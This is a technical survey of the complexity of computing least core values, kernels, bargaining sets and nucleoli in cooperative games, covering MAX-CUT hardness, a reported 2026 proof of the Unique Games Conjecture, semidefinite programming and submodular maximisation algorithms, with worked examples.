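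Xie explains how the new proof raises the fraction of constraints that can be satisfied from half to nearly all. The proof keeps many of the earlier theorem's techniques and adds a new way of encoding labels. Each label is a string of bits, and each constraint requires the labels at its ends to differ by a fixed string, much like the additions modulo 3 in the triangle above. The encoding tolerates a type of random noise that rarely changes the decoded label, so a correct labelling passes almost every check, but the noise still exposes encodings that do not correspond to a consistent labelling. "Majority is stablest" and the long code are used only in the later step from unique games to MAX-CUT. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, describing the new code as "some crazy recursive construction".

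OpenAI also released a separate proof that does not use unique games. It starts from established PCP results and shows directly that approximating MAX-CUT beyond the Goemans–Williamson constant is NP-hard, even on unweighted graphs with no loops or repeated edges. The reductions to games take such graphs as input. The 2007 reduction produces weighted graphs, so it needs an extra step to remove the weights.

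By either route, approximating the least core value within any fixed factor below 1.138 is NP-hard for supermodular costs and, by duality, for submodular profits. Chen and colleagues assumed the conjecture, but this is no longer necessary. The literature has been slow to drop the assumption. *No polynomial-time 7/8-approximation algorithm for MAX SAT* (November 2026) still includes it in its full title, although it cites OpenAI's proof of the conjecture.

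According to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of the released manuscripts the next day and repaired fourteen because of sign errors. The Unique Games proof remained in the collection, and Xie's survey describes it as of 11 October. Later that month, Buhai and colleagues cited the proof as a way to remove the conjecture from the assumptions of their hardness theorem.

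Researchers at MIT had meanwhile proved a related conjecture of Khot's. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), Dor Minzer heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Three days later, he and two students posted the first version of a paper on 4-to-1 games. In these games, the labels at one end of each edge form groups of four, and each label at the other end accepts any member of one group. In *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) prove that it is NP-hard to tell games in which all the constraints can hold from games in which almost none can. It is therefore NP-hard to colour a 3-colourable graph with any fixed number of colours. Their theorem does not give the 1.138 bound, because the reduction to MAX-CUT needs one-to-one constraints, and it is easy to decide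 whether all constraints of that kind can hold.

An NP-hardness proof needs only a polynomial-time reduction, and the polynomials here are enormous. Xie notes that the number of labels and the exponent of the running time in the new proof grow like a tower of exponentials as the permitted noise shrinks. The 2007 reduction then turns k labels into clouds of 2ᵏ nodes. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect hard instances among games with a few hundred firms, though it does rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a factor of 1.13 for games of every size, unless P = NP.

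The title of *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) refers to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that autumn. The hypothesis was that SAT takes exponential time. The bounds above require only that it takes more than polynomial time, so the refutation does not affect any of them.

### An estimate that meets the bound

For games built from graphs, no larger bound is possible, because semidefinite programming achieves 1.138. *SDP Gaps and UGC-Hardness for Max-Cut-Gain* (2009) sets out the method. Give each node i a number yᵢ, which is 1 on one side of the cut and −1 on the other. Then (1 − yᵢyⱼ)/2 is 1 if the edge between i and j crosses the cut and 0 if it does not, so MAX-CUT asks for the largest possible sum

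Σ (1 − yᵢyⱼ)/2

over all the edges. The semidefinite relaxation replaces each number with a unit vector in n dimensions and each product with an inner product. A computer can solve this relaxed problem to any desired precision in polynomial time. Let V be its optimal value. Every cut corresponds to a solution in which all the vectors lie along one line, so V is at least c*.

Goemans and Williamson showed that V cannot be much larger than c*. Choose a random hyperplane through the origin and put the nodes whose vectors lie on one side of it on the same side of the cut. If the vectors of two neighbours form an angle θ, their edge contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to V and crosses the cut with probability θ/π. Writing ρ for cos θ turns these two quantities into (1 − ρ)/2 and arccos(ρ)/π, the probabilities with which a dictator and a large majority pass the test. Their ratio is never more than about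 1.138, so the random cut contains at least V/1.138 edges on average. A maximum cut is at least as large as this average, and therefore

c* ≤ V ≤ 1.138 c*.

The algorithm and the hardness proof thus rely on the same geometry. The algorithm uses a random hyperplane to separate the vectors of two neighbours, and in the proof's test a majority function on many bits acts like a random hyperplane that separates two vectors at an angle of arccos(ρ).

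The five-cycle comes close to the worst case. Its optimal vectors lie in a plane, with neighbours at an angle of 144 degrees. Each edge contributes about 0.905, so V is about 4.52, which is 13 per cent higher than the least core value of 4. Any line through the centre that avoids the vectors still separates the ends of four of the five edges, so the cut obtained from the vectors is always a maximum cut here.

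We can use V as an estimate of the least core value without finding a cut. Charging each player its degree and imposing a penalty of V on breakaway coalitions keeps everyone together, because no coalition has a dissatisfaction greater than c*. This penalty is at most 14 per cent above the smallest one that would work, and guaranteeing at most 13 per cent is NP-hard. The cut from a random hyperplane also identifies a coalition that would gain nearly as much by leaving as any coalition could. For supermodular costs in general, the best known guarantees are weaker.

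The estimate can be improved when no firm interferes with many others, so that each node of the graph has at most d neighbours. Buhai and colleagues start from the same random hyperplane, but simultaneously adjust every node's assignment slightly towards the side favoured by more of its neighbours' positions. A node changes sides only if its vector is close to the hyperplane, where changing loses little and the neighbours' positions can make a difference. The gain from changing one end of an edge is proportional to the size of the shift, whereas the loss from changing both ends is proportional to its square, so a small shift improves the cut on average.

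Their algorithm guarantees a fraction of the maximum cut that exceeds the Goemans–Williamson constant by order 1/(d log d). Dividing its cut size by this fraction estimates the least core value to within a factor slightly below 1.138. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can exceed the constant by more than order (log² d)/d, unless problems in NP have efficient randomised algorithms. The 1.138 bound thus requires games with no limit on the number of neighbours. If every firm interferes with at most d others, a regulator can always estimate the value slightly more accurately than this bound, but the advantage disappears as d grows.

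## What algorithms achieve against these bounds

Semidefinite programming matches the 1.138 bound, but only for games built from graphs. For general supermodular costs, an algorithm can only query an oracle for the costs of particular coalitions, and the best possible factor is 2.

### Charging each player for joining

If the players are put in any order and each is charged what it adds to the cost of the players before it, the charges sum to v(N). When costs are supermodular, every coalition S pays at least v(S), because adding a player to everyone ahead of it costs at least as much as adding it to only the members of S ahead of it. The allocations with x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every S form the base polytope of the game. The Shapley value is in this polytope because it averages these charges over all orders.

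Schulz and Uhan prove that no allocation in the base polytope has a dissatisfaction above twice the least core value z*. For any S, adding the least core constraints of S and its complement shows that v(N) − v(S) − v(N∖S) is at most 2z*. Under any allocation, the shares of S and its complement add up to v(N), so this difference is the sum of their two dissatisfactions. In the base polytope neither dissatisfaction is negative, so that of S is at most 2z*.

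The factor of 2 is tight for some games. If two firms cost 2 together but nothing alone, the second to join pays 2 and has a dissatisfaction of 2, while an equal split makes the largest dissatisfaction 1. On the five-cycle, players who join in numerical order are charged 0, 2, 2, 2 and 4. Players 3 and 5 together pay 6 but would cost nothing as a pair, so their dissatisfaction is 6, while the least core value is 4.

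### An approximate search inside the ellipsoid method

Computing these charges takes only n oracle calls, but a regulator also needs the largest dissatisfaction to set the penalty. With x fixed, x(S) − v(S) is a submodular function of S, and maximising such functions is hard because MAX-CUT is a special case. Several algorithms come within a constant factor ρ of the maximum. Fixing x in the base polytope before searching adds a factor of 2, so the overall factor is 2ρ.

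Schulz and Uhan avoid this by choosing the allocation x during the search. They set a target γ and run the ellipsoid method over allocations. At each centre x, they find a coalition S whose dissatisfaction is at least 1/ρ of the maximum.

- If the dissatisfaction of S exceeds γ, x violates the constraint for S, and the method cuts the ellipsoid there.
- Otherwise no coalition has a dissatisfaction above ργ, and the method stops and returns x.

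If the ellipsoid shrinks to almost nothing before the method stops, no allocation meets the target, so z* is greater than γ. A binary search finds two arbitrarily close targets such that the method fails at the lower and stops at the higher. The higher target times ρ estimates z* within a factor ρ, and the method also returns an allocation that achieves this estimate.

Most algorithms for submodular maximisation require the function to be non-negative everywhere, but some allocations the ellipsoid method tries give coalitions negative dissatisfaction. Schulz and Uhan observe that an algorithm by Buchbinder, Feldman, Naor and Schwartz requires non-negativity only at ∅ and N, where dissatisfaction is always zero. Its approximation factor is 3, so they obtain the same factor for the least core value. Uhan had reached 3 + ε in 2008 with an older search algorithm.

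### From 3 to 2

A better search algorithm immediately improves the result. *Deterministic Algorithms for Submodular Maximization Problems* (Buchbinder and Feldman, 2015) gives one with a factor of 2. The algorithm considers the players one at a time and keeps two coalitions, X, which starts empty, and Y, which starts as N. For each player u, it either adds u to X or removes u from Y, so the two coalitions are equal at the end. Let a be the change in the function f from adding u to X, and b the change from removing u from Y. Because f is submodular, a + b is never negative, so at least one of the moves does not decrease f.

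An earlier randomised algorithm chose between the moves with probabilities proportional to a and b when both were positive. The deterministic version instead keeps a list of pairs (X, Y) with their probabilities, and solves a small linear program at each step to keep the list short. After n steps it has at most 2n + 1 pairs, and the algorithm returns the best. Buchbinder and Feldman prove that the average of f over the final list is at least

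½ max f + ¼ (f(∅) + f(N)).

Their proof uses the assumption that f is non-negative only to drop the second term, and the rest relies on submodularity alone. For dissatisfaction the second term is zero, so the algorithm works for every allocation x that the ellipsoid method tries. Combining it with Schulz and Uhan's theorem gives a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the least core value within a factor of 2 and finds an allocation under which no coalition has dissatisfaction above 2z*.

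### Two games that look the same to an oracle

Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák (2009) prove in *Maximizing non-monotone submodular functions* that guaranteeing an approximation factor below 2 requires exponentially many oracle queries. Their bound holds even for symmetric functions, which have the same value on S and N∖S. We can carry the bound over to the least core value by building a cost game from such a function.

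Let g be symmetric, submodular and non-negative, with g(∅) = 0. Choose a number mᵢ ≥ g({i}) for each player, write m(S) for the sum over S, and let

v(S) = m(S) − g(S).

- The costs are supermodular, because we subtract a submodular function from a sum.
- They are never negative, because submodularity gives g(S) ≤ Σ g({i}) ≤ m(S), where the sum runs over the players in S.
- By symmetry g(N) = 0, so v(N) = m(N), and charging each player mᵢ is an allocation. The dissatisfaction of S is then m(S) − v(S) = g(S), so z* is at most the maximum of g.
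- Adding the constraints for S and its complement gives 2z* ≥ v(N) − v(S) − v(N∖S) = g(S) + g(N∖S) = 2g(S), so z* is at least the maximum of g.

The least core value is therefore the maximum of g. If g(S) is the size of the cut around S and mᵢ is the degree of i, then v(S) = 2 · in(S), which is the game from the MAX-CUT reduction.

Feige and colleagues use two functions. The first is |S|(n − |S|), whose maximum is n²/4. The second depends on a secret division of the players into equal halves C and D. It equals the first whenever |S ∩ C| and |S ∩ D| differ by at most εn, but at S = C it reaches (½ − ε + ε²)n². Both functions equal n − 1 on each one-player set, so we can set mᵢ = n − 1 in both games without revealing which game is which. In the first game, each pair of players in a coalition adds 2 to its cost. In the second, a pair adds roughly 4 if the players are from different halves and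 roughly 0 if they are from the same half.

To tell the games apart, an algorithm has to query a coalition that is lopsided with respect to C and D. If the division is random, each query is lopsided with probability at most e^(−ε²n/8). An algorithm that makes fewer than e^(ε²n/16) queries will therefore almost certainly get the same answers in both games and return the same estimate. An estimate within a factor of β must be at most βn²/4 in the first game and at least (½ − ε + ε²)n² in the second. For any β below 2, no single estimate can meet both conditions if ε is small enough. Setting ε = 0.1, for example, rules out every factor below 1.64. With 100,000 players, an algorithm would need more than 10²⁷ queries to achieve such a factor.

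The factor of 2 is thus optimal for algorithms that make polynomially many queries, even with unlimited computation between queries, and the proof does not assume P ≠ NP. The bound applies only to the least core value, because the allocation that charges every player n − 1 is in the least core of both games.

### Costs that an algorithm can read

An algorithm that queries an oracle can't see how the costs are computed, but a real game comes with a description that the algorithm can inspect. Dobzinski and Vondrák showed how to hide the secret division in a description too, using a SAT formula with at most one satisfying assignment. *Local Distribution and the Symmetry Gap* (2015) summarises the technique. An error-correcting code turns each assignment into a division of the players. If S is lopsided with respect to the secret division, it is close enough to the corresponding codeword for a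 decoder to produce a short list of candidate assignments, which we check against the formula. If none satisfies it, we use the first function.

We can therefore compute the cost of any coalition quickly, but we cannot read the division from the formula without solving it. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the game is the first one. A polynomial-time algorithm with a factor below 2 would tell the two cases apart and prove that NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems with fast randomised algorithms that never wrongly answer "yes". *Settling the Approximability of Submodular Facility Location* (Elmachtoub, Natura and Neuwohner, 2026) uses the same technique to turn an oracle bound for a facility location problem into a computational one.

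For costs that are sums of small parts, Feige and colleagues start from parity equations with four variables each. Each variable has two players, one for "true" and one for "false", so each equation involves eight players. In the cost game that results from their function, a coalition pays for each equation according to how many of its eight players it contains:

- With fewer than four, it pays nothing.
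- With exactly four, it pays 0 if they form an assignment that satisfies the equation, 4/3 if they form one that violates it, and 2/3 if they include both players for some variable.
- With k > 4, it pays 2(k − 4).

The least core value is 8/3 for each equation, plus 4/3 for each equation that the best assignment satisfies. This comes to about 4 per equation if nearly all can hold and about 10/3 if only half can. Telling these cases apart is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm has an approximation factor below 6/5 unless P = NP. *Improved Inapproximability For Submodular Maximization* (Austrin, 2010) raises the bound for symmetric functions to 1/0.739, or about 1.35, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI's 2026 proof of the conjecture reduces this assumption to P ≠ NP.

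| How the supermodular costs are given | Factor achieved | No factor below | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges of a graph | 1.138 | 1.138 | P ≠ NP, given the 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture |
| Sum of small parts | 2 | 1.35 | P ≠ NP, given the 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture |
| Any fast procedure | 2 | 2 | NP ≠ RP |
| Value oracle | 2 | 2 | none |

### When the search is exact

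With submodular costs or supermodular profits, finding the most dissatisfied coalition means minimising a submodular function, which takes polynomial time. For supermodular profits, Maggiorano and colleagues also compute the nucleolus, the allocation that minimises the largest dissatisfaction, then the second largest, and so on. They look for a coalition S whose total share is the same in every least core allocation. This also fixes the total for the other players, so the game splits into two smaller ones, one on S and one on the rest. In the game on S, a coalition T is worth the larger of v(T) and the value of T together with everyone outside S, minus the outsiders' fixed total. Both smaller games again have supermodular profits, so the procedure can repeat until each game has one player.

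In the three-city example, the road between cities 1 and 2 earns 3, the road between 1 and 3 earns 2, and the road between 2 and 3 earns 1. The smallest cut separates city 3 from the others and has weight 3, so every least core allocation gives 1.5 to city 3 and leaves 4.5 for the others. In the smaller game, city 1 alone is worth 0.5, because it could pay city 3 its 1.5 and keep the rest of the 2 that their road earns. City 2 alone is worth 0, because its road to city 3 earns only 1, which is less than the 1.5 it would have to pay city 3. Each of the two cities gets what it is worth alone plus half of the remaining 4, so the nucleolus is (2.5, 2, 1.5).

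An earlier, unpublished manuscript claimed a polynomial-time version of this procedure, but Maggiorano and colleagues found a counterexample to a theorem it relied on. Their corrected algorithm does not need the ellipsoid method and is strongly polynomial, meaning the number of steps depends on the number of players but not on the size of the profits.

Some games with submodular profits are also easy, although the general case is hard. In an example from Schulz and Uhan, each player has a one-hour job with a deadline and earns a profit if the job finishes on time. A coalition's value is the largest total profit it can earn by scheduling its jobs on one machine. The sets of jobs that can all finish on time form a matroid, a structure in which a greedy algorithm finds the set with the greatest total weight.

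The greedy algorithm finds the most dissatisfied coalition when it runs on each player's profit minus its share. A player whose job is not scheduled adds nothing to the coalition's profit, so leaving it out never reduces the dissatisfaction if its share is non-negative. Players with negative shares are always included, and the greedy algorithm uses their full profits. Suppose three jobs are each worth 6 and due within two hours. The total profit is 12, and equal shares of 4 leave a difference of 2 for each job. The greedy algorithm picks two jobs, so the largest dissatisfaction is 4. This is also the least core value, because adding the constraints for the three pairs gives 24 ≥ 36 − 3z, so z ≥ 4.

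### Hardness that comes from large numbers

In Schulz and Uhan's scheduling games, firm i has a job of length pᵢ and pays wᵢ for every hour until the job is finished. A coalition runs its jobs on one machine, and the cheapest order is by decreasing wᵢ/pᵢ. If job i comes before job j, it delays j by pᵢ hours at a cost of wⱼpᵢ. The game is therefore like a graph game in which these delay costs are the edge weights, plus a fixed cost wᵢpᵢ for each job.

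The Shapley value charges each firm its fixed cost and half of every delay that involves its job. The dissatisfaction of S is then half the total delay between jobs in S and jobs outside it, and the usual argument with S and its complement shows that no allocation has a smaller maximum dissatisfaction. The Shapley value is easy to compute, but the least core value is hard to compute because it is half the value of a maximum cut.

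This maximum cut is easier to approximate than most because the edge weights come from only 2n numbers, but it is still NP-hard to compute exactly. If wᵢ = pᵢ for every job, the cut around S weighs p(S) · p(N∖S), which is largest when the two sides are as equal as possible, so computing the maximum cut solves PARTITION. For example, jobs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours can be divided equally, so the maximum cut is 5 × 5 = 25 and the least core value is 12.5.

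Schulz and Uhan's algorithm goes through the jobs in order and puts each one in S or outside it. It only has to store the total length on each side and the weight of the cut so far, because job k adds wₖ times the length already on the opposite side to the cut. When the lengths or weights are huge, there can be too many possible totals to track, so the algorithm groups totals within a factor of 1 + ε/(2n) of one another and keeps one representative of each group. Over n jobs, the errors multiply to at most 1 + ε. This is a fully polynomial approximation scheme, so a regulator can calculate the necessary penalty to within 1 per cent.

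An older scheme approximates the lowest cost of running the jobs on two machines, which is v(N) minus the maximum cut. Schulz and Uhan could not use it directly, because a small relative error in that cost can be a large relative error in the cut.

Computing the least core value of the weighted voting games that Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues studied is also hard, by reduction from PARTITION. Every winning coalition earns 1, so absolute and relative dissatisfaction coincide, and the earlier reduction for the cost of subsidising these games also applies to the least core value. The most dissatisfied coalition is the winning coalition with the lowest total share. Finding it is a knapsack problem, which we can solve by working through all possible total weights, so the least core value is again easy to compute when the weights are small.

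In a path game the same search is easy for numbers of any size. The players are the edges of a directed network, and a coalition wins if it contains a path from a source to a sink. *The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2015) treats each player's share as the length of its edge, so the winning coalition with the lowest total is a shortest path. If k is the smallest number of edges whose removal separates the source from the sink, paying 1/k to each edge in a separating set of that size gives every winning coalition at least 1/k. The network also has k paths with no edge in common, so at least one of these paths must receive at most 1/k. The least core value is therefore 1 − 1/k.

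### Profits above a threshold

When influencers earn σ(S) with no threshold, the relative least core value depends only on single players, as Chen and colleagues showed. It has the explicit form

r* = 1 − σ(N) / Σ σ({i}),

because sharing the profit in proportion to individual reach gives every player the same fraction, and by submodularity no coalition gets a smaller one. On the five-cycle, each influencer reaches four people alone and all five reach ten together, so r* = 1 − 10/20 = ½.

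With a threshold η, the reduction from SAT applies to the relative value. For the absolute value z*, Chen and colleagues propose two estimates. The first ignores the threshold and applies Schulz and Uhan's algorithm to the resulting game, which has submodular profits. Coalitions that the threshold excludes would earn less than η, so including them cannot raise the least core value above max(z*, η). The estimate is therefore at least z* and at most max(3z*, 3η). Their theorem has η in place of 3η, which does not follow from the lemmas they cite. Using the factor-2 algorithm instead would reduce both factors of 3 to 2.

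The second estimate treats every successful coalition other than N as if it earned exactly η. Chen and colleagues state that an algorithm can estimate z* this way to within σ(N) − η + 2δ, in time polynomial in n, 1/δ and log σ(N). This claim conflicts with their reduction from SAT, in which σ(N) = P, where P = η + 3/8.

- If the formula is satisfiable, three disjoint coalitions can each earn η, and one of them gets at most P/3. So z* ≥ η − P/3.
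- If it is not, give Q a share of P(2n + 1)/(6n + 2) and divide the rest equally. Every successful coalition then gets at least P/3 + P/(18n + 6) and earns at most η + 3/8. So z* ≤ η − P/3 − P/(18n + 6) + 3/8.

Repeating clauses until there are at least 24n of them makes P/(18n + 6) greater than 1, so the two cases differ by more than 5/8. With δ = 1/10, the stated error is at most 0.575, so an algorithm with the second guarantee could tell the cases apart and decide SAT in polynomial time. No such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

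### Averaging over coalitions

Chen and colleagues also propose replacing the largest dissatisfaction with the average over all 2ⁿ coalitions, counting negative dissatisfaction as zero. This average is convex in the allocation, so they can minimise it by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm picks a coalition at random. If the coalition is dissatisfied, the algorithm raises each member's share slightly, then moves to the nearest allocation with non-negative shares and the correct total. After σ(N)⁴n⁴/ε² steps, the expected error is at most ε. The algorithm returns the lowest average it has found. In practice, it estimates each average from a sample of coalitions.

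Sampling works here because a random coalition gives an unbiased estimate of how the average changes with the shares. It gives little information about the maximum, which may depend on a single coalition.

The average dissatisfaction may not reflect what makes the least core value hard to compute. In the influencer game on a graph with m edges and no threshold, the dissatisfactions of S and its complement add up to 2 · cut(S). The average dissatisfaction is therefore at least the average cut size, m/2, and giving each player its degree attains this bound. A five-cycle and a path with five edges both have a least average dissatisfaction of 2.5, but their least core values are 4 and 5.

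## SAT and quantified SAT for the kernel, the bargaining set and the nucleolus

The least core depends only on the largest dissatisfaction, whereas the kernel, the bargaining set and the nucleolus depend on comparisons between the claims of many players or coalitions, so testing an allocation for them generally takes more than one SAT question. Deng and Papadimitriou conjectured that, for graph games, testing membership in the kernel is NP-hard and testing membership in the bargaining set is harder still. Greco and colleagues proved both conjectures and found the exact complexity of each test.

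### Threats, objections and ordered lists

The kernel, the bargaining set and the nucleolus all use imputations, which are allocations that give every player i at least v({i}). Greco and colleagues illustrate the kernel and the bargaining set with a profit game in which a single player earns nothing, {a, b} earns 20, {a, c} earns 30, {b, c} earns 40 and all three players together earn 42.

The threat of player i against player j is the largest dissatisfaction of any coalition that contains i but not j. An imputation is in the kernel if, for every i and j, either i's threat against j is no larger than j's against i, or j receives only v({j}), which it could earn alone. With shares (4, 14, 24), each pair gets 2 less than it could earn. Player a threatens b through {a, c}, and b threatens a through {b, c}, so both threats are 2. The other threats are also 2, so the imputation is in the kernel.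 With shares (8, 10, 24), c's threat against a is 40 − 34 = 6, but a's threat against c is 20 − 18 = 2, so this imputation is not in the kernel.

The bargaining set is defined by offers instead of threats. An objection of i against j is a coalition S that contains i but not j, and a division of v(S) that gives every member of S more than its current share. To counter it, j needs a coalition T that contains j but not i and can give every member at least its current share, and members who are also in S at least what i offered them. An imputation is in the bargaining set if every objection has a counter-objection. If a, b and c have shares (8, 10, 24), c can object to a by offering 14 to b and keeping 26. Player a can't counter, because it would need 14 for b and 8 for itself, and {a, b} earns only 20. Player a could have countered if c had offered b only 12.

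This is Davis and Maschler's definition. The survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) contrasts it with Mas-Colell's version, in which whole coalitions object to one another. The complexity results below are for Davis and Maschler's definition.

Each imputation gives a list of the coalitions' dissatisfactions, sorted from largest to smallest. The nucleolus is the imputation whose list has the smaller value at the first place where it differs from any other imputation's list. In the three-player game it is (4, 14, 24), the only allocation that keeps every dissatisfaction at 2 or below. In the three-city game whose roads earn 3, 2 and 1, the largest dissatisfaction is −1.5 under both (3, 1.5, 1.5) and (2.5, 2, 1.5). Three coalitions have that value under the first allocation but only two under the second, which is the nucleolus.

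If a game has any imputations, its nucleolus is a single point in the kernel, and the kernel lies in the bargaining set. All three are therefore nonempty, and the interesting question is how hard it is to test whether a given imputation belongs to each of them.

### Questions that plain SAT cannot express

One dissatisfied coalition proves that an imputation is outside the core. Proving that it is outside the kernel requires a coalition that gives some player i a large threat against another player j, and evidence that no coalition gives j an equally large threat against i. The coalition itself is a short certificate for the first requirement, but there is no obvious short certificate for the second.

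The class Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle, where each query may depend on earlier answers. Kernel testing is in this class. For each pair of players i and j, the algorithm runs a binary search on h, asking the oracle whether some coalition with i and without j has a dissatisfaction above h.

A lexicographic form of SAT is a standard complete problem for Δ₂ᴾ. Given a satisfiable formula with variables p₁, …, pₙ, we read each assignment as a binary number, with 1 for true, pₙ as the first digit and p₁ as the last. The task is to decide whether the largest satisfying assignment is odd, meaning that p₁ is true in it. We can find that assignment by asking whether pₙ can be true, fixing its value accordingly, and repeating this for each variable down to p₁.

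A bargaining-set test asks whether every objection has a counter-objection. This matches quantified SAT, which asks whether, for every setting of some variables p, there is a setting of other variables q that makes a formula true. For example, for every p there is a q that satisfies

(p or not q) and (not p or q),

because q can copy p. If we add the clause (q), the statement becomes false, since p may be false. Questions of this kind define the class Π₂ᴾ.

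| Test of an imputation x | Complexity | Matching question about a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Is x in the core? | coNP-complete | Is it unsatisfiable? |
| Is x in the kernel? | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Is p₁ true in the largest satisfying assignment? |
| Is x the nucleolus? | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | Is p₁ true in the largest satisfying assignment? |
| Is x in the bargaining set? | Π₂ᴾ-complete | Can every setting of p be completed by some setting of q? |

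Each class contains the ones above it, and all of them equal P if P = NP. If the classes differ, some problems can be solved with one call to a SAT solver, others need polynomially many calls, and others cannot be solved even with polynomially many.

### The kernel reduction

Greco and colleagues turn a satisfiable formula F, with m clauses of at most three literals, into a graph game. The game has a player for each variable, each clause and each occurrence of a literal in a clause, plus two rival players, r and s.

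| Edge | Weight |
|---|---|
| A clause and each literal in it | 2ⁿ⁺³ |
| r and the variable pᵢ | 2ⁱ |
| s and the variable pᵢ | 2ⁱ, except that p₁ has 3 instead of 2 |
| Two literals in the same clause | −2ᵐ⁺ⁿ⁺⁷ |
| A literal and its negation in another clause | −2ᵐ⁺ⁿ⁺⁷ |
| The variable pᵢ and any literal "not pᵢ" | −2ᵐ⁺ⁿ⁺⁷ |
| r and s | whatever makes v(N) = 1 |

The imputation to test gives 1 to s and nothing to anyone else. Only s receives more than it could earn alone, so only threats against s matter. Player s can use the coalition {r, s} against any player except r. The edge between r and s has to offset all the penalties in v(N), so its weight is more than any coalition without that edge could earn. The imputation is therefore in the kernel exactly when r's threat against s is at most s's threat against r.

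Consider r's best coalition without s. A single penalty outweighs all the positive edges it could contain, so it contains none. It therefore has at most one literal from each clause, and no two of its literals contradict each other. A clause with its literal earns 2ⁿ⁺³, more than all of r's edges to variables together, so the coalition satisfies every clause before it considers the variables. It then includes every variable whose negation it has not used. These variables are the true ones in a satisfying assignment. Conversely, every satisfying assignment gives such a coalition. So r's threat is

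m · 2ⁿ⁺³ + A,

where A is the largest possible sum of 2ⁱ over the true variables, which comes from the largest satisfying assignment.

The same argument applies to s, except that the threat is 1 lower, because s already receives 1, and 1 higher if p₁ is true. The sums of 2ⁱ are all even, so this extra 1 cannot raise a smaller assignment's total above that of the largest. If p₁ is true in the largest satisfying assignment, the two threats are equal and the imputation is in the kernel. If p₁ is false, r's threat is larger by 1 and the imputation is outside the kernel.

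For example, let F be (p₁ or p₂) and (not p₁ or not p₂). The largest satisfying assignment makes p₂ true and p₁ false. Player r's best coalition adds the variable p₂, both clauses, the literal p₂ from the first clause and the literal "not p₁" from the second. It earns 32 + 32 + 4 = 68. With s in place of r, the coalition also earns 68, but s's threat is only 68 − 1 = 67, so the imputation is not in the kernel. Without the second clause, both variables can be true. The threats are 32 + 6 = 38 for r and 32 + 7 − 1 = 38 for s, so the imputation is in the kernel.

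The proof needs exponentially large weights to rank the assignments. If all weights and shares were small whole numbers, a threat could take only polynomially many values. An algorithm could then query an NP oracle about every value at once, so the problem would probably be easier than Δ₂ᴾ-complete problems.

### Objections that encode assignments

For the bargaining set, the reduction starts from a quantified formula with m clauses and n variables p₁, …, pₙ. Each pₖ appears only in the clauses (pₖ or not qₖ) and (not pₖ or qₖ), so qₖ must have the same value as pₖ to satisfy both. The players are the clauses, the literal occurrences, and two additional players, r and s.

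- Each clause has an edge of weight 1 to each of its literals.
- r has an edge of weight 1 to each literal made from a variable p.
- Penalties of −(m + 1) again separate contradictory literals and literals in the same clause. They also separate r from the clauses and from the literals made from the variables q.
- The edge between r and s brings v(N) to m + n − 1.

The imputation gives m to s, n − 1 to r and nothing to the others. Greco and colleagues show that every objection has a counter-objection except possibly those of r against s. To get more than n − 1, r has to recruit either pₖ or "not pₖ" for every k, which gives a coalition worth n. Each recruit has to get a little more than zero.

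A counter-objection has to give m to s, and no coalition without r can earn more than m. Its coalition therefore needs a literal for every clause, with no two literals contradicting each other, and it has nothing left to give any player that r has recruited. When r recruits a literal, s can no longer use it to satisfy its clause, so r has in effect made that literal false. A counter-objection exists exactly when some setting of the variables q satisfies the formula under r's choices. The imputation is in the bargaining set if and only if such a setting exists for every choice r can make.

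For the formula with the added clause (q), s receives 3 and r receives 0. Suppose r recruits the literal p from the first clause. Then s has to fill the first clause with "not q" and the third with "q", but a coalition containing both literals incurs a penalty. So s cannot answer the objection, just as the formula fails when p is false.

The weights in this game are at most polynomially large, so the hardness of the bargaining set does not depend on large numbers.

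### Small certificates that a system has no solution

To find the exact complexity of these tests, Greco and colleagues also needed upper bounds, and the simplest one concerns core emptiness. In a graph game, a negative cut is an easy certificate that the core is empty. This does not hold for marginal contribution nets, the rule-based format that Ieong and Shoham introduced in 2005. Suppose a net has three rules: a and b together add 5, b adds 2, and a without b adds 3. Then a earns 3 alone, b earns 2 alone, and together they earn 5 + 2 = 7. Such rules can describe any game, although some games need exponentially many.

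Even so, at most n coalitions are always enough to prove that a core is empty. The Bondareva–Shapley weights gave one reason for this, and Greco and colleagues give a geometric one based on Helly's theorem. By that theorem, if finitely many convex sets in n-dimensional space have no point in common, then some n + 1 of them have none in common.

Each core constraint x(S) ≥ v(S) defines a half-space, and so does x(N) ≤ v(N). If the core is empty, some set of at most n + 1 of these half-spaces has an empty intersection. This set must include x(N) ≤ v(N), because large enough shares satisfy all the other constraints. The remaining constraints in the set, at most n of them, form a certificate of emptiness that we can check by solving a small system of inequalities.

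In the game with pairs worth 20, 30 and 40, the three pairs are such a certificate, as they were for the hospitals. Their constraints together require the shares to total at least 45, but only 42 is available. No two of the pairs would be enough. For example, if we drop the constraint for {a, b}, the shares (1, 1, 40) satisfy the other two constraints.

The argument also works when v(S) is hard to compute, as long as each exact value has a short proof. Many optimisation problems lack such proofs. In *Cooperative Integer Programming Games* (2026), a coalition's worth is the optimal value of an integer program. A feasible solution proves that the coalition can earn at least some amount, so feasible solutions can certify that a given partition of the players earns at least K. Stability also requires that no coalition can earn more than its members receive, which feasible solutions cannot prove.

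The bargaining set needs Helly's theorem too. Once we fix i, j and a coalition S, an objection without an answer is a division y of v(S) that gives every member more than x does and satisfies

v(T) < y(T ∩ S) + x(T∖S)

for every coalition T that contains j but not i. This system has exponentially many inequalities but only |S| unknowns. If it has no solution, a few of its inequalities are enough to prove it, so an NP oracle can confirm that S gives i no such objection. Deng and Papadimitriou had sketched an upper bound of Π₂ᴾ, but their argument assumed that the offers have a limited number of digits.

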